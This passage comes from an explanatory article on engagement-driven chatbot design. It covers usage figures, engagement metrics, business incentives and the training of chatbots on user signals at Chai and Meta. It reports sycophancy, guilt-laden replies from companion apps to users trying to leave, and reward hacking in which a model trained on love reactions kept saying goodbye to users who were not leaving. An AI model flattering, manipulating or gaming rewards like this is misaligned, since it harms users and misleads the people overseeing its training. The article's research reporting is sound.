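# Engagement-driven design of conversational AI and why users find it hard to stop

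## What engagement means for a chatbot, and three ways of stopping

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use a chatbot every week. Companies that sell chatbots track engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by messages, minutes, days active or return visits. Engagement-driven design means building or tuning a product to raise those numbers.

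Much of what raises engagement is unobjectionable. For example, a chatbot that gives better answers will get more questions. But some people talk to a chatbot for longer than they meant to, or go back to it more often than they would like, and some of the features that keep them there benefit the company more clearly than they benefit the user. It is hard to say in general how much the design contributes, because that depends on the product and on what the person is trying to stop doing.

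### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot for many tasks. De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that developers design companions to sustain a long-term bond rather than finish a particular task, and to reply with empathy where assistants stay neutral.

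De Freitas reports that XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, has over 660 million users, while Character.AI has 28 million active users, Chai 4 million and Replika 2.5 million. "Users" and "active users" are different counts, so the figures for XiaoIce and Character.AI aren't directly comparable. Companions are common among American teenagers. A Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas cites, found in spring 2025 that 72% had tried one and 13% used one daily.

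General assistants have even more users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT's weekly users above 400 million early in 2025. By July of that year, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, there were 700 million, who sent 18 billion messages a week. That is a modest average of about 26 messages per user per week, though some people send that many in a morning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports the latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users. It may overstate the number of distinct people. In 2025, logged-in users were counted by account and others by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts could be counted twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out.

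In 2025, Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied what people use ChatGPT for by having automated classifiers sort about 1.1 million messages, each from a different conversation. No person read the messages. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas), information seeking or writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role play another 0.4%. A ranking by Zao-Sanders earlier that year had put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but it drew on posts and articles collected by hand, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that fixed a cover letter.

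The 1.9% figure still needs careful interpretation. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, it amounts to roughly 50 million messages daily. The sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users deleted, and everyone who opted out of having their messages used in training, and intimate talk may well be more frequent in all three. The figure also depends on how messages are categorised. Under a second scheme in the same study, 11% of messages were "expressing", meaning that the user voiced views or feelings and wanted neither information nor action. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public use, has separate questions on emotional support, deep conversation and role play, any of which another researcher might count as companionship.

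A rise in non-work use of a chatbot is not in itself evidence of companionship. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later. A separate work with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), finds that personal use accounts for between 55% and 64% of conversations in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Most of this personal use is managing everyday life, in a broad sense. Health and wellness is the main use in all four countries, followed by uses such as creative writing in Nigeria and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan.

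People seem to be using chatbots in more personal ways. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a rise in self-expression over time, and also that conversations about relationships, health or schoolwork run longer than requests for a translation or an image. In the data for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people mostly treat ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant but increasingly as a companion, and the companion use is overwhelmingly by voice. A person's choice of product doesn't settle how they will use it. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users mainly wanted company and 13 of 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted things done, but people in both groups moved between the two uses. One woman kept two Replikas, a "friend" for emotional connection and a "mentor" for her personal goals.

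### What the usual measures count

Companies measure engagement in several ways, and each measure can be high for largely unrelated reasons.

| Measure | What it counts | A good reason for a high figure | Another reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per session | Messages a user sends before a long pause | A lesson that proceeds step by step | Poor answers, so the user has to ask again |
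| Minutes | Time the user spends in the conversation | Absorbing work | The user meant to leave half an hour ago |
| Days active | Days with at least one message | The tool suits a daily task | Opening the app has become a reflex |
| Retention | Share of users who come back after a given time | They found it worth coming back to | Their history is there and moving it is a nuisance |
| Churn | Share of users who leave | They needed help with one visa application and got it | The product disappointed them |

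Retention is the share of users who stay over a given period, and churn is the share who leave. If 1,000 people open accounts in January and 600 of them are still sending messages in June, retention is 60% and churn is 40%, regardless of why the 600 stayed.

OpenAI's published figures show the same gap. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI presents this as deepening use, and it may be. But the count of tasks is a running total, so it cannot fall, and people who were finding it harder to do without the product would also send more messages. Such figures also measure the company's own interest only indirectly. Constantin reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that measures such as weekly users are "proxy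 metrics" that need a further step before they turn into revenue.

Finding out whether a user was well served requires measuring something other than message counts, such as whether the answer was right or whether the user, looking back, would spend the hour that way again. Chatterji and colleagues also measure satisfaction, using a classifier and direct feedback from users. On both, requests for information or advice score higher than requests to produce something. Satisfaction is a better measure of how well users were served than message counts, but people can be very satisfied with a wrong answer.

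### How a chatbot comes by its manner

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they have it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. In the second stage, post-training, developers tune it to produce replies that people judge to be good. They train it on example questions with ideal answers. They also have people compare alternative replies, and use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the chatbot. Where a question has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, developers can score the reply against that answer instead. Post-training typically adds safety limits too, and some companies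 also use user signals, which are user actions the company can log, such as clicking a thumbs-up.

Training of this kind pushes the model towards what people prefer at the moment of judging, and people tend to like several habits of speech that raise engagement. One is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. For example, if a user who has never worked in a kitchen plans to put all their savings into a restaurant, a sycophantic chatbot might reply, "You clearly have the instincts for this, so trust them and sign the lease." Another is relationship-seeking behaviour, in which the chatbot replies as a friend would, with simulated feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. It might say, "I was nervous about your interview all morning, so tell me everything." The two often occur together,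 but a chatbot can also flatter in an impersonal tone or deliver bad news warmly.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards what serves the company and against what they intended. On a website, this might be a five-step cancellation page. A chatbot can do it through wording, as when a user types goodnight and it replies, "Wait, there's something about you I've never dared to say." This is a dark pattern because the user intended to leave; in the middle of a conversation, the same line would only be relationship-seeking. The company's intention is harder to establish. Preference training can produce flattery and warmth even if nobody asked for them, and whether to call the result a design depends partly on what the company does once it notices.

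### Ending, quitting and switching

People who complain that they cannot stop using a chatbot may mean any of three ways of stopping, each with different obstacles.

Ending a conversation takes seconds or minutes. The person wants to close the app and go to bed, and may fully intend to return tomorrow. The conversation itself gets in the way when the chatbot ends its reply with a question, offers one more thing, or reproaches the person for leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms that found emotionally manipulative replies, including appeals to guilt, to users who were trying to leave. Researchers can study this quite cleanly by varying the reply to a goodbye and counting the messages or minutes that follow.

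Cutting down or quitting happens over weeks. It can be hard because users have to change a routine, lose help with work and, with companion chatbots, sometimes feel something close to grief. Some of the evidence comes from surveys. Firmer evidence comes from deactivation experiments, which pay randomly chosen users to give up a product for a time and compare them with others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, some of whom gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for a single day. They were fairly ordinary users. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, by their own account, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. But participants had to be willing to abstain for $40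 a week, so the study left out anyone who found that idea unbearable, and those are the people it would be most useful to know about.

The experiment also shows that whether people appear to have cut down depends on how their use is measured. Two weeks after it ended, the people who had abstained for longer reported clearly less use than the comparison group. Among those who also shared their ChatGPT logs, time spent and the number of messages had also fallen, but the difference between the groups was far too uncertain to count as an effect.

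A user who switches providers leaves one product but may use chatbots just as much. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty assistants during the experiment, a sensible precaution, since participants shut out of ChatGPT alone could have carried on with Gemini. The obstacle is the switching cost, which is the time, stored data or familiarity a user loses by moving. Some people avoid the choice by multihoming, or using two or more competing services at once. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that some consumers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. A boycotter who moved to Claude and one who gave up chatbots altogether would have looked the same in OpenAI's churn figures.

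A person can manage one of these acts and fail at another. Someone may end every conversation easily but start forty a day, or change provider in an afternoon and then talk for longer than before. A remedy for one problem may therefore not help with another. A chatbot that says a plain goodbye does little for a user who keeps coming back, and a tool for exporting chat history does not help a person who wants to quit.

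### Heavy use, habit, dependence and addiction

Heavy use describes only how much someone uses a chatbot. In their study of ChatGPT's voice mode, Phang and colleagues defined power users as people who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day. A programmer who sends two hundred messages on a working day and forgets about the chatbot on holiday is a heavy user but does not have a problem with it. A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers with little thought, such as opening the app whenever the lift is slow, and may take only two minutes a day. Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce, with distress when access ends or harm to other parts of life. One conversation a night can be enough if the person cannot sleep without it. Addiction is a clinical term, and it is disputed whether dependence on a chatbot ever qualifies.

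Phang and colleagues found that very high use went with more self-reported signs of dependence, both in ChatGPT's own data and in a 28-day trial with 981 people. The trial randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot and kinds of conversation, but not to heavy or light use. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether heavy use makes people dependent, dependence makes people use the chatbot more, or something else, such as a period of loneliness, causes both.

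The 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection may be a poor guide to how many people would find ChatGPT hard to give up. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, finds that emotional engagement is rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of voice. But in its trial, personal conversations were associated with lower emotional dependence at moderate levels of use, while non-personal ones tended to increase it, especially when use was heavy.

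## How chatbot companies earn money, and when longer use pays

Whether a company gains from a user who stays an hour longer depends on how it charges. Every reply takes computing power, so the extra hour always adds some cost, but the revenue it brings in varies widely. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a business built on consumer subscriptions, sales to organisations, fees from developers, and advertising. Only the developers' fees rise automatically with use, because developers pay for the amount they use.

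### What an extra hour brings in

Under a flat subscription, a person pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand. Extra use costs the company money, and it pays off only if it makes the person less likely to cancel or, where the plan limits use, leads them to buy a more expensive plan. ChatGPT Go, for example, costs $8 a month in the United States and gives people more messages, images and file uploads than the free version.

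Advertising ties revenue to use more directly, because more answers mean more places to put an advertisement. The subject also matters, since twenty messages about choosing a tent are probably worth more to advertisers than twenty about a poem. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising system uses several turns of a conversation to infer what a user wants, then runs an auction. A longer conversation about a purchase therefore gives the system more information about what the user wants.

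In-app purchases are common in companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six apps and found that all but one, the wellness app Flourish, sold premium add-ons. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertisements. An extra hour of use earns nothing from add-ons unless the user buys one, but it gives the app more chances to offer them. A person halfway through a story with a favourite character may also be easier to sell to than one who has just opened the app. They also note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of games but lose many users in the long run. An app that expects to lose most of its users within months has a reason to sell to them early.

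A free chatbot can also support a larger business. Google puts AI-written answers in its search results, and Meta offers an assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Longer use costs these companies more in computing, but they may earn the money back by keeping people in the app or learning things that help sell advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. Longer chats can also lose a platform money, since people chatting with an assistant aren't scrolling past advertisements.

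De Freitas and colleagues argue that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit from longer engagement. For subscriptions, this holds only under certain conditions.

### A worked example

Lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from a customer before the customer leaves. A new customer pays in the first month. If a constant share *c* of customers leave each month, the probability that the customer is still paying is 1 − *c* in the second month and (1 − *c*)² in the third. If the monthly margin (price minus the cost of serving the customer) is *m*, the expected total is *m* × [1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + …], which equals *m* / *c*. If 5% of customers leave each month, the average customer pays for 20 months.

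All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Monthly revenue | Monthly serving cost | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | $20 | $8 | 5% | $240 |
| Same use, fewer cancellations | $20 | $8 | 4% | $300 |
| Longer use, fewer cancellations | $20 | $11 | 4% | $225 |
| Shorter use, fewer cancellations | $20 | $5 | 4% | $375 |
| Ordinary use, with advertisements | $22 | $8 | 5% | $280 |
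| Longer use, with advertisements | $24 | $11 | 4% | $325 |
| Ordinary use, computing 13 times cheaper | $20 | $0.62 | 5% | $388 |
| Longer use, computing 13 times cheaper | $20 | $0.85 | 4% | $479 |

Cutting churn from 5% to 4% adds $60 to each customer's value if nothing else changes. But if the company cuts churn by getting people to talk for longer, and serving each customer then costs $11, each customer is worth $15 less than at the start. Because churn has fallen by a fifth, the company gains only if its margin falls by less than a fifth, from $12 to above $9.60. Longer use therefore pays as long as the serving cost stays below $10.40.

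Without advertisements or cheaper computing, the most valuable customer in the table is the one who gets an answer quickly, leaves, and keeps subscribing. This is the main reason to think a subscription business has little to gain from prolonging conversations. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues similarly that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul".

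The argument assumes that satisfaction keeps people subscribing, but some stay because they have forgotten about the payment. These subscribers are very profitable because they cost almost nothing to serve. Companies can also count visits much more easily than they can find out whether an answer was good. If people tend to stop opening the app before they cancel, managers will want them to open it more often, whether or not they have anything to ask.

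Advertising changes the result because longer use brings in money as well as costing it. In the table, ads earn $2 a month from an ordinary user and $4 from one who stays longer, enough to make the longer use worthwhile for the company.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If the $8 and $11 serving costs fell 13-fold, both would be under a dollar, and how long people keep subscribing would be almost the only thing that mattered to the company.

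Serving costs are unlikely to fall that fast. Roodman and Bye measure what customers pay, and they suggest that part of the early drop comes from companies briefly charging a premium for a new level of performance. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Companies also rarely keep offering the same model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall for a fixed level of performance at 5- to 10-fold, but finds that the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. A company that moves its subscribers to each new model may therefore still lose money on long conversations.

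### Choosing between advertisements and subscriptions

OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, which works out to less than $1 per user per year. The average is higher among people who see advertisements, since many users have plans or live in countries without them. Even so, a subscriber to the $8-a-month plan pays $96 a year, so a provider has good reason to worry about advertisements that drive away future subscribers.

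*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how a provider chooses when to show advertisements to users who don't subscribe. In each period, a user sends one query, and the provider answers with or without an advertisement. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, for example to a rival. An answer with an advertisement earns money if the user reads it. An answer without one earns nothing at the time, but adds to the user's good experience of the product, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Repeated advertisements make users more likely to leave for good, but also push some into paying to avoid them.

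The provider's best policy is a cutoff rule. It should show an advertisement when

*R* × *P* ≥ *β* × (*F*<sub>free</sub> − *F*<sub>ad</sub>),

where *R* is the revenue if the user reads the answer, *P* is the probability that they do, and the two *F* terms are the expected future profits after an answer without and with an advertisement. The discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the provider gives to the future. For example, suppose an advertisement would earn 5 cents, the user has an 80% chance of reading the answer, and leaving it out would raise future profit by 6 cents. With *β* at 0.95, the provider compares 4 cents now with 5.7 cents later and leaves it out.

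Providers should therefore show fewer advertisements to people who strongly dislike them, and more on queries that advertisers pay well for. An answer costs the same to compute with or without advertisements, so computing costs don't affect the immediate comparison, but they matter for users who are close to subscribing. The provider has more reason to persuade these users to subscribe by giving them an answer without advertisements if free users are expensive to serve, and less if subscribers are. A fall in both costs could therefore lead the provider to show either more or fewer advertisements.

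Zhang and colleagues also find that stronger competition favours ad-free answers. This finding depends partly on the assumption that the long-term advantage of such answers doesn't shrink as rivals improve. The assumption is plausible if annoyed users can leave easily, but less so if their history and habits keep them from switching.

In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, a provider that always showed advertisements earned more early on but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. One that never showed them kept the most users but gave up the most early revenue. The best policy showed advertisements some of the time and adjusted to each user. Because the users were simulated, these results depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence of how many real people would leave.

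The model also has something to say about when profit and welfare point the same way. Zhang and colleagues define welfare as the provider's profit plus the user's benefit, and prove that the profit-maximising and welfare-maximising choices agree whenever one choice is more profitable by a large enough margin. They conclude that the two can differ only when the provider is nearly indifferent. But "nearly" can cover a lot. The margin that guarantees agreement is

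2*U* + [2*β* / (1 − *β*)] × *ε*,

where *U* is the most a user can gain or lose from a single query, and *ε* is the larger of *U* and the corresponding limit for a period of paid use. With *β* at 0.95, as in the simulation, the margin is at least 40 times *U*. If a query can be worth up to 10 cents to the user, agreement is certain only when one choice earns the provider at least $4 more than the other over the whole relationship. The two may well agree below that point too, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

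A more basic limit is that the model assumes each user sends one query per period, so it can't capture what a provider might gain by stretching a conversation from five messages to fifty. It also doesn't distinguish people who return because the answers are good from people who return out of habit. The model supports the claim that too many advertisements can be bad business, but it can't show that a provider funded by subscriptions would want conversations to be short.

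### What companies say and what they do

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it added. In the same statement, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. These return rates also measure engagement, and they are the engagement measures most closely linked to subscription income.

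The New York Times reported in November 2025 that an OpenAI memo had set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal without trying to lengthen conversations, since a person who asks one question a day counts as much as one who talks all evening. But the goal gives staff a reason to bring people back on days they would not otherwise have come.

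Advertising gave OpenAI a new reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a "last resort", but in January 2026 he confirmed that it was coming and cited the cost of running AI systems, according to the news site Storyboard18. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It also promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

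ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults on the free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. They appear below the answer, with a label. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

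OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. By 21 October, the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a format introduced that month that can show product pictures while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

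A company could keep the promise about time spent and still try to increase the number of answers people request on subjects that interest advertisers, which is what advertising under answers depends on. One of OpenAI's rules does weaken this incentive where it would be most worrying. When the test began, the company barred advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so a long night-time talk about depression would cost OpenAI money and earn nothing from advertisers. The company would benefit only if the person came back or subscribed.

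Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic has kept Claude free of advertisements. A flat-rate Claude subscription therefore falls under the first part of the table, where an extra hour of use only adds to the company's costs unless it makes the subscriber more likely to stay.

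## How users' behaviour becomes a training signal

A company that earns more when people return can try to train its chatbot to bring them back. Post-training makes this fairly easy, because a reward model can learn to predict almost anything the company records. Developers can train it on expert judgements of accuracy, but they can also train it on whether people wrote back, in which case it will give high scores to replies that get an answer, whatever the reason people answered. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of training on users' behaviour. OpenAI has described an update in which feedback from users helped to make ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

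### Conversation length at Chai

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried to make the companion app Chai more engaging. Its chatbot ran on a small open language model, GPT-J, that had been tuned on novels. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took their labels from the app's logs. In one scheme, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send a set number of further messages, such as two. In another, they labelled a reply as good unless the user pressed the button asking for a different one. They trained reward models on these labels and left the chatbot itself unchanged. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

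They measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. The best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
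| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version raised that to about 13.

Avoiding replies that people reject barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as training for length did. That gap is larger than the margins of error, which are about 4.5 points on each retention figure. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, whose users with the longest sessions came back less often. Zo's users weren't assigned to long or short sessions, so the pattern could reflect differences between the users themselves. Chai's experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that a company that depends on subscriptions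 would be unwise to train for length alone.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. Because 84% of the ratings were four stars, they carried little information, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Logged behaviour is free and plentiful, and it was also more useful to Chai than the ratings.

### How Meta trains its characters

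In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe a much more elaborate process at Meta, whose stated goal was to raise engagement. It produced fifteen versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Nobody can calculate directly how adjusting a model's internal numbers will change how many people return next week, so the team trained on substitutes for that measure and then checked the result on real users.

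Each cycle starts with real conversations. The team filters them for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicates and balances the rest. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no more than 3% may come from any single character.

Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply. The team discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to favour replies that are long or full of emojis.

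The rankings train a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. The reward model gives each reply *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the context: the character's instructions and the conversation so far. If annotators chose reply *y*<sub>c</sub> over reply *y*<sub>r</sub>, the loss for that pair is

−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

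The function *σ* converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the total loss, which pushes the scores of preferred replies above those of rejected ones.

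Annotators' preferences are hard to predict. Nie and colleagues report results for four reward models. The last one picked the preferred reply in about 75% of comparisons drawn from existing conversations and in 65% of those that annotators made while chatting themselves, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A second group of models predicts user signals. The team tried five: whether the user writes again within ten minutes, gives a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or leaves written feedback. Only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep.

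The team then uses the scores to choose what the chatbot learns from. For each sampled conversation, a model generates several candidate replies, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set if it clears a threshold. The user-signal predictions serve as extra scores in this ranking. The team trains the chatbot to imitate the selected replies, makes small corrections for safety and style, and then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates new replies to stored conversations, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour.

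This training scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't directly teach the chatbot to plan ten messages ahead. It depends on a steady supply of recent conversations. When the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's users instead of older ones, the number of messages from active users appears to have risen by about a tenth, based on a 10.6% gain in the measure Meta calls depth.

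### What breadth and depth measure

Meta tests each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who keep the old one. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at least once during the week.

Suppose a test group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 talk to a character. If each of the 200 does so on 3.5 of the seven days, breadth is 10%. If they send 8,000 messages between them, depth is 40 messages. The largest gains Meta recorded, which came from different versions, were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In this example, they would raise breadth to 10.9% and depth to about 48 messages.

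| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate on user traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% |

\* Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

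Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures. This slightly overstates the result for version 8, whose breadth fell by an amount well within the margin of error. Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users ask for pictures added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and version 10 began sending pictures without being asked.

Depth requires more careful interpretation than breadth because it excludes users who sent no messages. If a new version put off people who would have sent a single message, the average among the remaining users would rise even if nobody wrote more. Breadth rose in most of the same tests, so this probably isn't the main explanation. A week is also too short to tell whether the extra use lasted or was due to novelty.

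The average reply shrank from 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) in version 1 to 45 in version 15, so longer replies don't explain the results. But the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. The team also tracked refusals, preachiness and how well characters kept to their instructions, and several of these improved a great deal. None of the published measures shows whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

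### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on user signals

The last column of the table gives the win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. A win rate of 50% means neither version wins more often. Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on conversations from users, at 70.7%, but people who received it used the characters no more often and sent fewer messages. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%.

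Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply for which the reward model's scores no longer reliably predicted what people liked. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims to keep win rates below 65%. That limit looks rather arbitrary, since version 14 reached 68.1% and was among the most successful. Judging from the single failure, the gap seems the better warning sign.

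User signals had further problems that made them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to score flattering farewells highly. People also tend to skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when the full answer arrives, so training on these ratings would favour a long answer over a useful question.

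The share of positive reactions also differs between activities such as romantic role play and image generation. A signal model can therefore predict reactions well from the activity alone. It can also score the latest reply highly because the user was already in a good mood earlier in the conversation.

Correcting the reward model doesn't remove every unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. The team now also cleans the training conversations.

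### Love reactions and early goodbyes

Another Meta team did train directly on a user signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "love" reaction on Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Users heart only about one reply in a thousand. The team chose this reaction partly because it predicted retention. If a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For a user with an even chance of staying, that would mean a 52% chance instead of 50%. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

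The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but the result is still a correlation. People who like a product give it hearts and also come back to it, so a chatbot that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict love reactions (hearts). Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in real love reactions. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on love reactions.

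In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate weight raised love reactions by 9.7% and the heavier one raised them by 28%, from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

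Love reactions increased, but the average score from the helpfulness reward model dropped from 1.53 to 1.46 with the moderate weight and to 1.28 with the heavier one. Safety violations in testing rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% with both weights. Replies became more cheerful, and love reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The heavier weight also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of the chatbot's replies containing the word therefore rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had given no sign of leaving, and one sample reply answers a greeting by saying how nice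 it was to chat.

Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The signal was chosen because it predicted retention, but training on it produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations early. Han and colleagues report no effect on retention itself and leave training for retention directly to future work.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

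Training on users' reactions can also teach a chatbot to treat different people differently, because the conversation or stored memories may contain a good deal of information about the user. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so annotators' rankings can only teach it what pleases annotators on average.

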